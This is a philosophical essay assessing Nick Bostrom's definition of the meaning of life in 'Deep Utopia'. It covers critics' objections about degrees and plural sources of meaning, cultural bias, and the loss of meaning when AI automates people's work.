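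None of the three conditions requires effort. If a purpose can be just an aim that a person lives by, loving the good can qualify even for someone who gained the ability overnight. If a purpose has to involve work, she would need to turn down the shortcut, and her years of study would start to look like golf, where players deliberately avoid the easiest way to get the ball into the hole. She could answer that love is better when it grows slowly than when it arrives complete, just as thirty years of friendship are better than an implanted memory of them.

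## Is the account a good theory of meaning, and does it answer the worry?

Few critics have examined the definition itself. Most respond to the book as a whole, as Scott Alexander does in his *Book Review* when he asks whether sport and religion would survive in a solved world. Specialists have hardly discussed the account either. Metz's June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the meaning of life mentions *Deep Utopia* in a list of applied work, along with writing on smartphones and midlife crises. Metz does not include Bostrom's theory among the eleven kinds of objectivist theory he lists.

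Hammerton is the main exception. He doesn't find the theory groundbreaking, because it recombines familiar elements, but he thinks it is worth considering alongside its rivals. In his view, Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory of meaning allows people to lead highly meaningful lives in utopia, but Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against the alternatives. Hammerton suggests Bostrom might reply that he never meant to go deeply into the technical side of value theory.

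The missing defence matters because a theory that allows meaning in utopia is reassuring only if there is good reason to believe it. Bostrom drops Metz's requirement that people produce value, so he needs a reason for dropping it that doesn't depend on wanting life in utopia to count as meaningful.

The case of the researcher who works for forty years and never finds a cure is part of such a reason, since few people would call her life meaningless. But suppose a colleague works just as hard, for the same reasons, and does find a cure. Many people would judge the colleague's life more meaningful. Bostrom's definition gives no basis for that judgement, because both women meet all three conditions. Perhaps success adds to meaning without being necessary for it. In that case people in utopia could have meaningful lives but would miss the extra meaning that success brings.

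Life in utopia may have more meaning on some rival theories than on Bostrom's. Most objectivists tie meaning to doing something, but according to the encyclopedia, a few philosophers have recently argued that being loved can give a life some meaning. On this view, a utopian whose friends love her would have some meaning in her life even if she pursued nothing. On Bostrom's account, their love could give her life meaning only by giving her a purpose.

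Another possibility comes from a debate about infinity. If the universe already contains infinite value, nobody can add to the total, and some philosophers have concluded that nobody's life can matter. One reply is that meaning comes from being the source of something valuable, even if the total stays the same. This would also help a composer in utopia, since she would still be the source of her quartet even if machines could have supplied an equally good one.

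### Does a meaningful life need one purpose?

Under Bostrom's definition, a purpose either is the meaning of someone's life or is not, but most philosophers think that meaning comes in degrees. Many also think that it has several sources, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some think these sources are too varied for any single principle to cover.

A woman might teach part-time, raise two children, sing in a choir and nurse her father through his last illness, without any single activity filling her life. On Bostrom's account, none of these activities would then be the meaning of her life, but almost nobody would call her life meaningless.

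The best reply is that the definition is about *the meaning of* a person's life, not how meaningful the life is. The teacher's life could be very meaningful even if no single purpose is its meaning, just as a book can be full of good ideas without having a thesis.

This reply protects the definition but weakens what Bostrom can conclude from it about utopia. If having a meaning is separate from being meaningful, a utopian could have an encompassing purpose and still lead a less meaningful life than people do now, or lack such a purpose and lead a meaningful one. People who fear that utopia would be meaningless are probably worried about how meaningful their lives would be, which the definition doesn't measure.

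Bostrom could connect the two questions with a modest extension of his account. He could say that a life is more meaningful the more its purpose fills it and the stronger the reason for that purpose. This version fits the consensus about degrees of meaning much better. It is also less comforting, because a person who lives by quiet values would have less meaning in her life than Mandela had in his, unless some quiet values provide reasons as strong as the injustice of apartheid did.

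Several sources of meaning are harder for the account to accommodate. Bostrom could say that the teacher has one purpose after all, to look after the people and the music she loves. But if any list of worthwhile activities counts as one purpose, nearly everyone who lives decently will meet condition (i). If only some lists count, Bostrom needs a rule for deciding when several aims make up a single purpose, and his definition doesn't contain one.

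Single actions raise a similar problem. Rescuing a child from a burning building seems meaningful even if it takes ten minutes and the rescuer then returns to an aimless life. The encyclopedia uses this example against theories that define the meaning of a life as whatever makes sense of it within a wider frame of reference. Bostrom's account resembles these theories in one way, since he thinks people who state the meaning of their lives are explaining what they are up to. The example also counts against his account if he wants to explain everything that makes lives meaningful.

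One could also make the opposite objection, that a whole life is too large to have a purpose. In a 2026 argument quoted in the encyclopedia, Weinberg says that the point of an effort lies in some end outside it, but a person's life already includes everything they value in it. Particular activities can therefore have a point, but a whole life cannot. Condition (iii) seems to give Bostrom an answer, at least for some purposes. The researcher works towards a recovery that would take place in her patients' lives and not in hers, so her life can be directed at something beyond it. The answer is less convincing for someone whose purpose is to love beautiful things, because the loving happens entirely within that person's life, even though the things exist outside it.

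The definition also leaves open whether the person has to care about the purpose. On Susan Wolf's influential view, meaning arises when someone is attracted to something that deserves attraction. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Mother Teresa who finds her charity work boring and feels alienated from it. On Wolf's view, her work would give her life no meaning. Metz would say that it gives her life some meaning, but would give it more if she took pride in the work. This Mother Teresa seems to fully meet Bostrom's definition, because charity fills her life and the needs of the poor give her a strong reason to embrace it, whether or not she does.

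Bostrom could easily add that the person must actually embrace the purpose. This requirement would change little in utopia, where people could give themselves any enthusiasm they lacked. Unlike Peer's passion for table legs, such an enthusiasm would be for something that already deserved it.

### Would everyone want a purpose?

Another critic, Peter McCluskey, doubts that a guiding purpose is as important as Bostrom assumes. In a review on his blog Bayesian Investor, he writes that he would expect his feelings about having a guiding purpose to change greatly if he lived for millions of years. He thinks Bostrom concentrates too much on satisfying the values of the people who now debate AI and utopia, and that these values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions.

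McCluskey also complains that Bostrom treats it as a minor detail that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. This seems to McCluskey a stronger argument than the book's main points. It would be a simpler solution, since people who can live well without a purpose don't need to search for one that machines can't take over.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says that Bostrom asks his question about people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". People in other cultures have wanted honour, victory over their enemies or descendants as numerous as the stars, and Hanson thinks they would find much less in the book about how to fulfil their desires. He recalls that people in the USSR supposedly expected aliens to be communists, because aliens would have to be very smart. He thinks it is a similar mistake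 to expect today's values to survive into the far future.

Hanson is also more interested in what vastly more capable beings would do in such a world than in what someone like him would do. Ginevra Davis raises the same issue in *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, in Arena Magazine. She finds it odd that Bostrom considers only how humans would fare, since a world where people could remake themselves at will would mostly contain other kinds of beings.

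These objections weaken the claim that purpose is important more than they weaken the definition, which allows for purposes that Bostrom's circle might not share. Founding a great family could be the meaning of a patriarch's life if he had a strong enough reason from outside his everyday concerns. Even a monk who spends fifty years learning not to cling to purposes has, in a way, a purpose that fills his life. The definition also doesn't imply that everyone should want such a purpose. If the critics are right, the idea specific to one culture is that a life without such a purpose is missing something.

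An objectivist could answer that a change in what people want would prove nothing about what is worth wanting. If people stopped caring about truth, it might still matter just as much. But by the same reasoning, that many of Bostrom's readers want a purpose does not prove that purpose matters.

Bostrom recognises the difficulty. Talking about AI companions on Clearer Thinking, he said it can be very hard to form an opinion that reflects more than "your own idiosyncratic upbringing and personality". He also said a post-instrumental world might require people to give up or fundamentally rethink some of their values. Perhaps the wish for an encompassing purpose would be one of those values, though we can't tell from his definition.

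### The lecture that never finishes

Some readers complain that the book builds up to a question and then doesn't answer it. Davis reports in Arena Magazine that a fictional dean cancels the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the ultimate meaning of life. A reviewer whom Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias calls this "an abrupt oops, out of time", and objects that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers when he should have attempted the harder task of making specific predictions.

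Bostrom's definition allows the meaning of life to vary from person to person, as shoe size does, so a single answer was unlikely. Still, he could have said more about which purposes he thinks would qualify, and for whom.

The interrupted lecture does suit his stated aim of preparing readers to deliberate. On Clearer Thinking, he said he hoped that whoever decides about the future won't just reach for a ready-made thought or project a passing mood onto it. He wants the book to provide useful concepts, but also to encourage generosity, open-mindedness and playful contemplation, because he thinks people's answers may depend a good deal on the attitude they bring to the question.

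One of Hammerton's criticisms holds even by this standard. Besides his theory of meaning, Bostrom has a second reason for optimism, which is that even if lives in utopia had less meaning, they could be rich enough in other ways that this might make up for it. People could feel immense pleasure, have intense experiences of beauty, and fully use their enlarged intellectual and emotional capacities. Hammerton points out that Bostrom suggests this without defending an account of how to weigh different kinds of value against each other when judging a life. Without such an account, nobody can tell whether these other goods would make up for the lost meaning.

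Some comparisons don't require weighing one good against another. Bostrom mentions a world just like the present one except that no child gets leukaemia, which everyone can see is better. But suppose a doctor could either keep her present life, with a purpose that meets all three conditions, or move to a utopia where she would be far happier but have no such purpose. Bostrom's definition would help her see what she would be giving up, but not how much added happiness would make up for it. People deliberating about humanity's future would face the same choice on a much larger scale.

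### Losing a meaning one already has

Utopia might offer plenty of purposes without replacing the ones people lost in reaching it. Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom's thought experiment overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and the meaning and values of human life, because work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. If he is right, the loss would persist even when no one remembered what jobs were.

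The claim that a meaningful life requires work seems too strong if "work" means paid employment, since full-time parents and amateur scholars can lead meaningful lives without it. The claim is more plausible if "work" means any serious effort. But people in utopia could still work in that sense, for example by spending decades mastering the violin, and the dispute would be about whether effort can be meaningful when nobody needs its results.

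Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, makes a more limited argument that doesn't depend on an intrinsic tie between work and meaning. He accepts that people could in principle lead meaningful lives without jobs. He is concerned with the transition, when AI has taken many people's jobs but society is still organised around work. He sets the solved world aside, and accepts that the harm he describes may not arise where nobody has worked for a long time.

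Some philosophers say that people who lose their jobs can find meaning elsewhere. John Danaher, for example, argues that people already achieve excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if they didn't have to earn a living. Scripter replies that other sources of meaning can exist, and even be better, without being available to a particular person. He calls this the accessibility problem.

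The problem arises because people build their lives around particular activities over many years. Scripter borrows Bernard Williams's term "ground projects" for undertakings central enough to someone's life to help give it meaning. Scripter's example is a long-haul lorry driver whose sense of himself depends on life on the road. If self-driving lorries replace him, he can't simply switch to music or sport. He may have neither the training nor the interest, and the habits that made driving meaningful to him may get in the way.

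The loss can be worse in a society that treats having a job as proof that someone contributes, because people who lose their jobs may come to see themselves as failures. Scripter thinks a universal basic income may be necessary but would not reduce this part of the loss.

He also names two kinds of loss. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in one person's life, and a "meaning wipe" is the disappearance of a whole kind of source, such as a trade. AI could cause both at once. A driver who loses his job today can apply to another firm, but he couldn't if the occupation had vanished.

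Bostrom's definition fits part of this argument. If one purpose fills a person's life and the reason for it disappears, a few pleasant hobbies won't replace that purpose. But the definition misses some of what Scripter describes. If the driver simply loved the road, his reason for driving came from his own everyday existence, so it fails condition (iii). On Bostrom's account, driving was never the meaning of his life, so he didn't lose that meaning when he lost driving. Yet his loss seems real, and it seems natural to call it a loss of meaning.

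Autopotency would make it easier to take up new purposes, because the driver could give himself a passion for something else overnight. He might reasonably refuse, because it would mean giving up part of who he is. Scripter doesn't extend his argument this far, but if a solved world arrived within a human lifetime, its first inhabitants would include people like this driver.
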